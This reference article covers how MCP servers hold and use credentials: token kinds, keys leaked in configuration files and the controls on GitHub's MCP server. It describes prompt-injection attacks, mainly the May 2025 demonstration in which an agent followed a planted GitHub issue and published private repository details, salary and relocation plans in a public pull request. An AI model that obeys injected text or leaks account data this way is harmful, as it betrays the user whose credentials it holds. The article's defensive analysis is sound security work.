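# MCP tools that hold credentials and act on a user's accounts

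## How an MCP tool gets access to an account

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and services, such as code repositories, databases and email. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Before then, a developer who wanted a language model to work with GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, usually wrote a separate connection for each AI application. With MCP, one connecting program can serve every application that follows the standard. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) described it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The project that maintains MCP counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

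Much of what people connect this way requires a login. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. It can read a public web page without anyone's permission, but to close a ticket, query a company database or send an email, it has to act through somebody's account. To do that, it needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. The credential's permissions limit how much damage can be done to the account if the agent makes a mistake, someone deceives the agent, or a thief gets the credential.

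### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server. The server is a program that offers tools to the agent and passes the agent's requests on to a service such as GitHub. A tool is one named operation, such as reading a file or opening a pull request (a proposed change to someone's code). Each tool has a plain-language description, which the model reads, and a list of the inputs it accepts.

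Many MCP servers are small programs that run on the user's own machine. The host starts these local servers and exchanges messages with them directly. A remote server runs elsewhere and typically serves many clients at once over the network. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, place local servers inside the same trust boundary as the host, while remote servers need the same protections as any other web application.

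According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so without further restrictions a malicious one can read the user's files even if it holds no tokens. A remote server doesn't get this access to the user's computer, but it may store credentials for many users, in which case a single break-in can give an attacker access to all of their accounts.

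### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "close issue 14 in my repository", where an issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. The host has already requested a list of tools from every connected server and merged the lists into one for the model. The model selects the tool that updates issues and writes a tool call, a short structured text that contains the tool's name and its inputs (the repository, the number 14, and the new state "closed") but no password or token.

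The host intercepts the call, determines which client should send it, and may ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it lets each application decide how the user and the tools interact.

The client now passes the call to the server. A local server already has its GitHub token, which it read at launch from its environment, the named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends this method for local servers and applies its sign-in rules only to servers that clients reach over the web. If a remote server uses those rules, the client attaches a token to the call and to every later request. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. It also checks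 the token's scope, meaning the operations and resources the token permits, and refuses any call outside it.

The server then turns the tool call into a request in GitHub's format and attaches the credential for GitHub. For a remote server that connects to an outside service, this should be a different token from the one the client sent. Zhou and colleagues describe such a server as both guarding its tools against unauthorised clients and acting as a client of GitHub or Slack. Forwarding the token it received, which developers call token passthrough, violates the specification. GitHub checks that the credential is genuine and still valid, and that it permits changes to issues in this repository, then closes issue 14. The server returns the confirmation to the client, which adds it to the conversation, and the model reports the result to the user.

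GitHub checks only the token, not whether the user intended the request. A request to close issue 14 looks the same whether the user asked for it, the model confused issue 14 with issue 41, or a sentence on a web page led the model to make it. Better authentication does not help GitHub tell these cases apart, because authentication succeeds in all three.

The model does not need to see the token, and a well-built server keeps it out of the model's context (the text it is working from), because a language model can repeat anything in that context. However, the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return a "handle", a string of characters that the model passes back in the next call. The Model Context Protocol guidance on tools acknowledges that on a server without any sign-in, this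 handle is necessarily a bearer token, meaning that it works for whoever presents it, so in that case the conversation does contain a secret.

### What a tool "holds"

People speak of tools that "hold" sensitive data, and the phrase covers three situations that call for different precautions.

A tool may hold a stored secret, such as a GitHub token in the server's environment. Anyone who copies the token can use it from another machine.

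A tool may also hold data in the sense that it can fetch them. The private repositories are stored at GitHub, with no copy on the laptop, but the tool can fetch them with one call. Databases and code repositories often contain keys for other services, so a token for one account can give a tool access to several.

Finally, the data may already be in the model's context because an earlier call fetched them. Revoking the original token then stops new fetches, but the text stays in the conversation, in any logs the host keeps, and possibly in the inputs of later calls to other tools. In the Model Context Protocol design, each client maintains the security boundary between its server and the others. But the model works with the tools of all servers together and can copy a line from one server's answer into a request to another. The NSA notes that servers with no direct connection can still receive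 information that the client shares freely.

The agency also describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the client expose the user's messages. The researchers did not need to steal the WhatsApp credential, because the trusted server used it normally and the messages leaked afterwards.

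Even an honest tool's inputs can be exposed on the way to the server. The current MCP specification lets a server's developer copy chosen inputs into the header of the web request, so that network equipment can route the request. The specification advises against copying passwords, tokens or personal data there, because that equipment can read the header.

### Keys and tokens compared

MCP tools commonly use three kinds of credential. An API key is a string that a service gives to a program, usually on behalf of a developer or a project. A personal access token is a string that a user creates at a service so that a program can act as that user. An OAuth token is issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user sign in at a service and grant a program limited access without giving it a password. All three are normally bearer credentials, so anyone who steals the string can use it to get access.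 The table shows how they usually differ in other respects, though services vary.

| | API key | Personal access token | OAuth access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The service, to a developer or project | The service, when a user creates one in the account settings | A sign-in server, after the user consents |
| How long it lives | Usually until someone deletes or replaces it | Until a date the user chooses, or indefinitely where the service allows it | Often minutes or hours, though a refresh token can renew it |
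| How finely one can limit it | From a single function to the whole project, depending on the service | By type of operation and, at some services, by individual repository or project | By the scopes that the service defines and the user grants |
| How to revoke it | Delete it; every program that shares the key stops working | Delete it in the account settings | Withdraw the program's access; a token already in circulation may work until it expires |

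The MCP documentation recommends OAuth for remote servers, with good reason. Zhou and colleagues observe that fixed keys often suit a single user who sets everything up by hand, but offer no standard way for many users to sign in, consent and link their accounts. An OAuth token can still give a tool broad access. One whose scope covers all of a user's repositories permits more than a personal access token for a single repository. The short life of an OAuth access token also offers less protection if the program keeps a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another sign-in. The NSA criticises the MCP specification for leaving token renewal and revocation to whoever builds the system, and for setting no mandatory expiry. A server can therefore comply with the protocol whether its tokens last an hour or for years.

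### The reach of a tool

How much an agent can do with an account depends on more than the credential. The framework for judging it here is this reference's own. It defines a tool's reach as everything the tool can read, change or delete with the credential behind it, and treats that as the overlap of three sets:

reach = what the token permits ∩ what the server's tools expose ∩ what the host lets through

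A token might permit reading, writing and deleting in ten repositories, while the server offers tools only for reading and writing, and the host asks the user before every write. The agent can then read all ten repositories without asking the user and write to them with the user's approval, but it can't delete anything.

The token's limits are more dependable than the others because the service enforces them on its own machines, where a deceived agent or a faulty MCP server cannot change them.

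What the tools expose depends on the server's code and can change. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to tailor its list of tools to the scopes of the client's token, which keeps the model from attempting calls that would fail. But the NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without fresh approval. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it later. Even a single tool can expose nearly everything the token permits if it accepts any database query.

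The host's limit depends on settings and on the user's attention. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can run in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and a user who has approved forty harmless calls may not read the next one closely. A host could automatically stop only the calls that change something, but it would need to know which calls do. Servers can attach labels that describe how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

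If the agent can read the token, only the token's own limit still restricts what the agent can do. Coding agents can often read it because they open files and run commands on the user's machine. An agent that finds the token can send its own requests to GitHub, bypassing both the server and the host's rules for that server. In the example, it could now delete all ten repositories, and so could a thief who had the token. It therefore matters a good deal where a server's token is stored.

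How much a tool can access is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A tool that reads a thousand public files can do almost no damage with them. The severity of a failure depends on what the agent can read, whether that information can leave the system, and whether anyone can undo the agent's changes. A user can reopen a closed issue with one click, but nobody can recall a sent email, and a deleted database can be restored only if there is a backup that the same credential could not delete.

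### Deceived agents and the lethal trifecta

The model can do harm within this reach by mistake, but most security research on MCP concerns deliberate deception, particularly indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an issue, an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the result of a tool call is added to the conversation, as in the last step of the request above. The model receives the attacker's text through the same channel as the user's instructions and cannot reliably distinguish those instructions from data phrased as instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account, only the ability to write something that the agent will later read. On a public repository, anyone with a free account can file an issue.

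The agent in the last paragraph is a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program with legitimate rights that somebody tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. The attacker cannot read the private repositories, but the agent can, so the attacker gets the agent to read them. The term also has a narrower use in the Model Context Protocol guidance, which applies it to remote servers that sit between clients and another service. With these servers, a user's earlier consent can let an attacker's client obtain access without the user approving it.

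A third version places the confusion in the server. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, argues that a server cannot identify the user who began a request, even when it acts with high privileges. This is true of a server that uses one shared key for everybody, but a remote server that follows the current rules can get the user's identity from the token it has checked. Even then, the server can identify whose account it is using but not whether that person wanted the call.

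The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule fits agents badly because the user usually creates the token before the tasks exist. Someone who connects a GitHub server on Monday to summarise issues may want it to merge code on Thursday, and a token broad enough for both allows merging from Monday. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client should first request the scopes that the server lists as necessary, then request more if the server refuses an operation for lack of permission. Each new request should also include the scopes the client already has, so that it doesn't lose them and the user doesn't have to sign in repeatedly. As a result, permissions accumulate over the life of a connection unless somebody removes them.

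A more specific test for data leaks is whether a system has what Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may carry an attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. An injected instruction can then find the data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of the three stops that particular attack. Willison writes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) that in most attacks on MCP, the user has created the combination by connecting several servers, each of which might be safe alone. But a single server can provide all three, and he gives the servers for GitHub and the database service Supabase as examples.

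An attacker can extract data through any place where the agent can write and the attacker can read, including a reply to the attacker's own support ticket. A read-only setting can therefore prevent leaks as well as unwanted changes. Willison still considers the risk enormous even with a read-only database connection. One possible reason, based on the reach framework, is that the setting blocks leaks only through that server, while the same agent may have an email or browser tool from another.

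The trifecta tests for data theft but not for destruction. An agent can delete a customer database without being able to send data out, and perhaps without an attacker. It only needs a tool that can modify the database and a token that permits the change.

MCP tools that take actions are common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 50.6% only read data, 13.4% support reasoning, such as calculation or planning, and 36.0% act, for instance by editing files, sending emails or making payments. The tools that act account for 64.8% of downloads, and their monthly share rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. A language model classified the tools, and people who checked samples agreed with 81% of its labels.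 The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, leave out remote servers that need no installation, and count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so they cannot show how often agents change anything. They are more informative about what people make available to agents, because the model can use an installed tool whether or not the user had it in mind.

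## API keys and tokens in configuration files

To set up a local GitHub server like the one in the earlier example, a user typically creates a personal access token in GitHub's account settings and pastes it into the host's configuration file. This plain text file lists each server, the command that starts it and the values it needs. When the user opens the host application, the application starts the server and passes it the token from the file, as Winterford, Vakil and colleagues describe in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (2025), a study from the identity company Okta. The GitHub server in the study stopped with an error if the file contained no token.

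Some hosts let the user add a server without editing the configuration file. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user types the API key into the command that adds a server, and the command writes the server's entry to a file on disk. The user may therefore have a key stored in plain text in a file they have never opened.

The host usually passes the key on as an environment variable, as the protocol recommends. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version of the specification that introduced OAuth, did not specify how the key should get into the environment. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, writes that almost all of the first sample servers relied on broad credentials that never expired, such as GitHub's older type of personal access token or a database username and password. The official examples have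 since changed, but thousands of developers had already followed the pattern in their own servers.

OAuth would make the pasted key unnecessary, but many services don't support it. Winterford and colleagues also looked at a forerunner of MCP, the plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. They found that 75% used an API key, 20% a username and password, and 5% OAuth. They attribute this largely to the sign-in methods the security products already had.

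### Who can read the key

On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can usually open any file that belongs to the user who runs it, so malware needs no special privileges to read the configuration file. Winterford and colleagues point out that two common password-stealing programs, Vidar on Windows and Atomic Stealer on macOS, already search the folders where Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code keep their settings.

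Local MCP servers all run as the same user, so one malicious server can collect the keys of all the rest. The Okta study cites a preliminary analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which rated 8% of the MCP servers uploaded to GitHub as suspicious. An unstated number of those contained code that looked for passwords and keys in prompts and sent them to an outside address. A suspicious server is not necessarily malicious, but a user who installs a dozen servers from strangers is trusting each of them with every key in the configuration file. A coding agent with access to the user's files can also open that file.

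Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, examined several popular servers and hosts in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025). The official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database took long-lived credentials from the command that started them or from environment variables. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let every user of the computer read it. Winterford and colleagues later observed the same permissions on the default configuration files of Visual Studio Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. These permissions matter mainly on shared machines, and the risk may be smaller than it sounds, because Trail of Bits shows the permissions of the file but not those of the folders above it, which can also keep other users out. Restricting the file to its owner does not stop malware that runs as the owner from reading it.

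Automatic backups also copy the key to other disks or to cloud storage unless someone excludes the folder. Running the server in a container, a sealed-off environment for a single program, still exposes the key to anyone who can inspect the container's settings. A key in the start command is more exposed than one in an environment variable, because on many Linux systems any user can list the running programs with their full commands.

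Some users type the key into the chat and let the model pass it to the server. Trail of Bits found a program, Superargs, built for this purpose. The key then becomes part of the conversation, where a malicious server may be able to steal it, and the host may save the conversation to disk. Cursor and Windsurf, another code editor, stored saved conversations with permissions that let every user on the computer read them.

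A volunteer-built server for the design service Figma combined both problems. It accepted the user's token through a tool call and saved it in a file that other users could read and, depending on the computer's settings, also change. An attacker who can change the file can replace the token with one for their own Figma account and so get the victim to save confidential designs there.

### Keys in public repositories

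A key in a configuration file can end up on the public internet. Cursor stores the configuration for a project-specific server in the project's folder, and developers commonly manage such folders with Git, a program that records every version of every file. If the configuration file contains a key, a developer who publishes the project publishes the key with it. Sharing the file is useful because it gives everyone on the project the same servers. The head of Hush Security, a company that studied these files, argues that everything in them is meant to be shared except the secret.

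Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, collected the code of 19,402 MCP servers for *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*. They found that the setup guides for 9,294 of them (48%) recommend keeping secrets in a .env file, a plain text list of environment variables. They consider this insecure, but Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* recommends environment files as an alternative to writing keys directly into the configuration. A separate file lets the developer share the configuration without the key, provided that Git is set to ignore that file, but it doesn't protect the key from malware on the developer's machine.

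In September 2026, Hush Security published a study of how often keys end up in public files. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, the researchers searched GitHub for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use and analysed about 82,000 files. They checked whether each credential slot, where a server's environment values and sign-in details go, held an actual value, a reference to a value stored elsewhere, an instruction to ask the user, a placeholder, or nothing. To separate secrets from harmless values, they looked for the known formats of particular providers' keys and measured how random the characters were. For values in no known format, they also considered the name and length of the entry.

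Hush's percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| The slot contained an actual credential | 12% | All credential slots |
| The credential had no recognisable provider format | 55% | Credentials written into the files |
| The credential was of a type that is broad and non-expiring by design | 24% | Credentials written into the files |
| The credential gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database | 53% | Credentials whose scope Hush could classify |
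| The credential did not expire by default | 80% | Credentials with a defined expiry policy |
| An earlier version of the file contained a secret missing from the current one | 243 of 7,681, or about 3% | Credential-bearing configurations whose history Hush examined |

The 12% is a share of slots, not of files or users, and one file can have several slots. Empty slots and placeholders count in the denominator, so the share among configurations that people use is probably higher. Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out copied repositories and secondary branches and limits the results for each query. That reasoning works for the number of exposed keys, but a percentage from an incomplete sample can be too high or too low.

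Hush did not test any of the credentials, so the study does not show how many still worked. The 24% describes types of credential, and an owner may have restricted or cancelled a particular one. The 55% is still a practical concern for anyone who relies on software that scans for leaked keys, because these scanners are most reliable with formats they recognise. The unrecognised group includes tokens for companies' internal MCP servers, which make up 31% of the credentials Hush found.

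GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports how many exposed secrets were valid, a test missing from Hush's findings. The company, which makes scanners for leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. The true number of valid secrets may be higher, since many kinds have no automatic check. The 8.8% figure can't be applied to Hush's findings because the two companies used different files and detection methods.

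The harm from these valid keys would vary widely. In GitGuardian's breakdown, about a third were for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which search or collect web pages. A thief could use one of these at the owner's expense but would probably find little private data. Another 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain the database's address, username and password, so a thief may need nothing else to read the data.

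Skverer's study for Astrix examined the credentials that MCP servers require. Skverer found 5,205 code repositories on GitHub and had a language model read each one's README, the document that usually explains how to install the software. About 88% of the servers required credentials: about 53% used API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% used a type the model could not determine. Among servers with a known credential type, static keys outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

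A README is weak evidence of what the code does, and Skverer acknowledges that the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials. The sample also favoured popular repositories. The headline figure is "over 5,200" servers, but about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real MCP server. If the percentages cover only the real ones, they describe roughly 3,600 servers.

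Astrix and Hush sell products for managing the credentials of software and AI agents, and GitGuardian, Okta and Trend Micro also do business in this field. All five companies benefit if customers consider the problem serious. But Trail of Bits, whose article promotes no such product, describes the same practice, and the counts consistently show that long-lived keys in plain text are common. The counts do not measure how often anyone has misused one of these keys.

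### Why a leaked key must be revoked

Deleting a key from the file leaves it in Git's history, where anyone with access to the repository can find it. Hush looked back through at most seven earlier versions of each configuration, so it would have missed keys deleted before then. A developer can rewrite the history, but copies that other people have already downloaded will still contain the key. Since these keys are bearer credentials, anyone who has a copy can use it.

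Only the service that issued the key can disable every copy at once. The owner has to revoke the key there and create a new one for the programs that need it, a process called rotation. If the owner creates a new key without revoking the old one, the old copies still work. It makes sense to revoke the key before cleaning up the repository, because someone may find it in the meantime.

Owners often fail to revoke leaked keys. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found to be valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. This sample covers secrets of all kinds, most of them older than MCP. The company says teams leave secrets active because they are afraid of breaking a running system. Giving each MCP server its own key reduces that risk, because revoking a key then disables only one server.

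Revoking a key also has no effect on what a thief has already taken. If the key opened a repository or database that contained other keys, the owner has to replace those too. The service's access logs, where they exist, may show whether anyone used the key.

Keys that never reach a public repository can still leak in large numbers. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025, attackers hid credential-stealing code in software packages that developers install. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of the compromised machines and found 33,185 unique secrets. About 44% of the machines had more than ten secrets, and 59% were automated machines that build and test software. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a similar attack through LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, which collected cloud credentials and API tokens from developers' machines.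 Neither account gives the number of stolen secrets that came from MCP configurations.

### What a credential store changes

Trail of Bits recommends that services support OAuth with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. Where a service doesn't, it advises the developer of the MCP server to put the key in the operating system's encrypted credential store, such as Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows. It advises users to choose servers that use OAuth or the credential store, and to tighten file permissions by hand only as a last resort.

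Some hosts now make the second option easier. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) explains that Claude Desktop can install servers as packaged extensions and encrypt their keys in the system's store. It encrypts only the settings that the extension's developer has marked as sensitive. Visual Studio Code's configuration file has a section for input variables, which let an entry refer to a key without containing it. The file can also restrict which files and network addresses a server may use, as Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* describes. That restriction addresses a different weakness, since it can prevent one local server from reading another's key.

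For hosts and servers without such support, a small program can fetch the key. Oliveira and Fiser found no way for Claude Desktop's configuration file to refer to a stored secret, so they wrote a script that takes the key from the system's store and starts the server with it. Astrix released a similar program that uses a secret manager, a central service where an organisation keeps its credentials and controls who can retrieve them. The configuration file then contains no key that someone could back up or publish by accident.

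In both cases, the server still receives the key as an environment variable. Malware running as the same user may be able to read the key from the running server or request it from the store, depending on how strictly the system separates programs. A secret manager can also replace keys on a schedule, which shortens the useful life of a stolen copy, but storing a key in one does not by itself make the key expire.

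Moving a key to an encrypted store also doesn't change what the key permits. Skverer says that Astrix's own program leaves an overly broad key as broad as before. If the token in the GitHub example can delete ten repositories, it can still delete them when it is kept in an encrypted store. A deceived agent doesn't need to find the token, because the server retrieves and uses it on the agent's behalf.

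A credential's scope has to be set when it is created. Winterford and colleagues give the server for Auth0, a sign-in service, as a good example. It signs the user in through OAuth, stores the credentials in Keychain on macOS, and removes them when the user signs out. It also selects no permissions by default, so an administrator has to choose each one.

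## The GitHub server and a token that covers private repositories

A token with broad permissions can expose private data even if nobody steals it. Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server.

### The demonstration of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the account by the two researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They used a GitHub account of their own with demo repositories. One was public and contained a simple version of the game Pac-Man. The others were private and contained personal projects and sensitive details about the account's user. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's server and chose Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The attack took four steps:

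1. Playing the attacker, the researchers filed an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can.
2. Playing the owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues in that repository.
3. The agent fetched the issues, came to the planted one and followed it. It read from the private repositories, using the access that the owner had given the server.
4. The agent opened a pull request in the public repository with what it had found.

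The planted text was an indirect prompt injection written as an ordinary request. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the request was to add more information about the project's author and a list of the author's other repositories to the project's README. It included a claim that the author did not care about privacy.

The pull request exposed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. The owner would have had to accept the change before it reached the README, but anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, as heise online points out, so a review at that stage comes too late to keep these details private.

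By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive owner could have noticed the attack at least twice, first when a task about the public repository led to a call that named a private one, and again when the agent was about to publish a salary. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual calls, though it gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that keeping the prompts helps only if the user checks every detail of each action.

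The GitHub server was legitimate and worked as designed, whereas the deception in the earlier WhatsApp demonstration came from a malicious server. The GitHub server provided the whole lethal trifecta by itself, because its tools could read private repositories, fetch text written by strangers and write where strangers could read.

### What GitHub's tokens permit

A GitHub token can never do more than its owner can. How much less it can do depends on the kind of token.

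The older kind is the classic personal access token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that it covers all repositories in the owner's personal account and in organisations the owner has access to. Its scopes select types of operation, so the owner can't restrict it to particular repositories. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that "repo", the most important scope here, gives full read and write access to public and private repositories and permits some management of an organisation's projects and team memberships. A narrower scope, "public_repo", excludes private repositories. Deleting an entire repository requires a separate scope, but "repo" is enough to delete the files in it.

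GitHub (2022) introduced a second kind, the fine-grained token, in October 2022. Its owner chooses one account or organisation, selects the repositories, and sets permissions for each type of operation. For example, a token might allow reading the issues of a single repository and nothing else in it. An organisation can also require its own approval before a fine-grained token can access its resources.

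Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub. This doesn't expose secrets, but it means an agent whose token is limited to certain repositories can still come across text written by strangers in any public one.

GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible, but lists several gaps in what they can do that it plans to close. A developer can't use one to contribute to a public repository where they aren't a member, or to work in several organisations at once. Someone who contributes to other people's open-source projects may therefore need a classic token for part of the work, and may find it easier to use that token for everything.

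In its June 2026 guide to the server, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the necessary permissions, but its list of minimum scopes starts with "repo". GitHub also gives "repo" as the required scope for most of the server's tools, including those that only list issues or read files. A user who follows this advice with a classic token grants all the access that Invariant's attack needs.

A user of the remote server, which GitHub hosts, can sign in instead of pasting a token. The company behind the host application must first register it with GitHub, either as an OAuth app or as a GitHub App. An OAuth app uses the same scopes as a classic token. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, such an app can request access to public or private repositories only for the user's account as a whole, and it can't request read-only access to source code. Signing in through an OAuth app may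 therefore give the agent wider access than a fine-grained token would. A GitHub App has the same permissions and choice of repositories as a fine-grained token.

Companies can also run one copy of the server for many employees. In January 2026, GitHub added a mode for this in which each request includes the user's OAuth token (GitHub, 2026). If a request has no token, the server uses a personal access token from its own environment instead. An administrator who leaves a token with broad permissions there may let users do things on GitHub that they were never given permission to do.

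### One user, three tokens

Suppose a developer has one public and twelve private repositories, all in a personal account. The agent reads a planted issue and follows the instructions in it, as in the demonstration. The GitHub server offers its default tools, the host has no other tools, and the developer has chosen "Always Allow". What the attacker can do then depends on the token's permissions.

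| Token | What the agent could read | Where it could publish on GitHub | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write everywhere | All thirteen repositories | The public repository and, with a classic token, other people's public repositories | All thirteen repositories |
| Read and write on the public repository only | The public repository and anything else that is public on GitHub | The public repository | The public repository |
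| Read-only everywhere | All thirteen repositories | Nowhere | Nothing |

Read and write access to every repository allows the leak that Invariant demonstrated. If the token is a classic one, the developer would be at risk even if all thirteen repositories were private. The agent could read the planted text in someone else's project and post the private data there, for example in a comment. It could also create a new public repository, since the server has a tool for that.

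If the token covers only the public repository, the issue still deceives the agent, but GitHub refuses requests for private repositories, so the pull request contains nothing from them. With full write access, the agent can still change the project's code or merge a stranger's pull request, which could be worse than a leaked salary if other people run that code. In the demonstration, the developer only asked the agent to look at open issues, so a much narrower token, with permission only to read that repository's issues, would have been enough.

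Read-only access to every repository requires a fine-grained token, because every classic scope that allows a program to read private code also allows it to make changes. With the fine-grained token, the agent can read all thirteen repositories, so the private text enters the model's context. When the agent tries to open the pull request, GitHub rejects the request because the token doesn't permit writing.

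A read-only token stops the leak only if nothing else in the conversation can send data out. GitHub refuses writes made with that token, but if the same host also has an email or browser tool, the agent can send the private text out through that. A coding agent may also be able to publish on GitHub itself by running Git with the developer's own saved login, which is a separate credential with separate permissions.

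The same problem arises if the developer combines the two safer tokens. A fine-grained token has one set of permissions for all its selected repositories, so a developer who wants to read everything but write only to the public repository might connect the server twice, with a different token each time. The model could then read private text through one connection and publish it through the other. For this attack, that is no better than one token with read and write access everywhere. The two tokens reduce the risk only if the developer uses them in separate conversations.

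### Which steps GitHub's server can interrupt

GitHub's server now has several controls that affect this attack.

| Control | Step it can interrupt | Is it on by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown mode | An outsider's text reaches the model | No |
| Removal of hidden text | An outsider's text reaches the model, if people can't see it on the page | Yes |
| Choice of tools | The agent reads private data or publishes it, depending on which tools the user leaves out | The default tools permit both |
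| Read-only mode | The agent publishes the data | No |
| Scanning for secrets | The agent publishes a recognisable key or token | Yes, for public repositories |
| Filtering by token scope | None | Yes, for classic tokens |

Lockdown mode and read-only mode could each have stopped the demonstrated leak, and the user has to switch both of them on.

GitHub introduced lockdown mode in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). For each item from a public repository, the server checks whether the item's author has push access, meaning the right to change the repository's code. If not, the server returns an error or leaves the item out, so the model never receives the text and can't follow any instructions in it. Private repositories are exempt from this check.

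Lockdown mode may have a gap. In its June 2026 guide, GitHub lists the affected calls as those that fetch a single issue or pull request, its comments, its sub-issues or its reviews. The list does not include the tools that list or search issues, or the call that fetches the changed lines of a pull request. In the demonstration, the agent found the planted text by going through the list of issues. The guide may be incomplete, since GitHub promises in its general description that the server will show only content from people with push access, and that would cover lists too. An owner who plans to rely on the mode should test it with a harmless issue from a second account.

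Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test from August 2026. A tester at the Japanese IT company tried to read two issues in GitHub's own repository for the server, one from an outsider and the other from someone who probably had push access. The server refused both, apparently because the tester's token wasn't allowed to look up other people's permissions. It is reassuring that the server withholds content when its check fails. But the test didn't show whether the filter works in a repository that the user owns, and it suggests that lockdown mode is of little use for reading other people's projects.

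Lockdown mode also makes an agent less useful to owners. Most people who report bugs in a public project can't change its code, so the agent can't see their reports. DevClass made this objection in 2025, when the filter was only a proposal, and called the filter an interesting but crude solution. GitHub's own guidance for automated workflows lists sorting issues from all users and detecting spam as reasons to turn the mode off, if the workflow has other safety controls. The owner in the demonstration wanted help with issues from the public, which lockdown mode makes difficult.

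Removing hidden text doesn't have that drawback. The server deletes invisible characters, unsafe web formatting and text that GitHub doesn't display, so an attacker can't easily hide instructions from people while showing them to the model. This wouldn't have affected Invariant's issue, because its text was visible.

Read-only mode removes every tool that changes something, even if the user has requested it by name. It blocks publication through this server about as well as a read-only token does. But the token the server uses keeps its permissions, so the setting offers no protection if a thief or a coding agent gets hold of that token.

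Choosing individual tools takes more care. GitHub enables the groups for repositories, issues and pull requests by default, and together they contain everything the attack needs. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* shows how to exclude specific tools, such as the one that opens pull requests. Excluding only that tool would have blocked the route the agent took in the demonstration, but the agent could still have leaked the data another way. At least seven other tools in the default groups can write text to a public repository, for example by commenting on an issue or saving a file. A user who wants to block publication should turn on read-only mode, or allow a short list of tools and check each one.

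Filtering tools by scope doesn't reduce what a token can do. When the server starts with a classic token, it looks up the token's scopes and hides the tools that the token couldn't use anyway. GitHub presents this as a way to reduce clutter and avoid errors. With a fine-grained token, the server shows all tools, and GitHub refuses the calls that the token doesn't permit. With OAuth sign-in, the server asks the user for a further scope when a tool first needs it. Listing issues and reading files both require "repo", so the user will probably have granted it already for the harmless part of the task and won't see a new request before the agent reads private data.

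GitHub's scan for secrets addresses a different kind of leak. It blocks keys and tokens from the agent's answers and from actions such as creating an issue, unless the user overrides the block. But GitHub (2025) states that the scan won't stop leaks of other data, so a salary or a plan to move abroad would get through.

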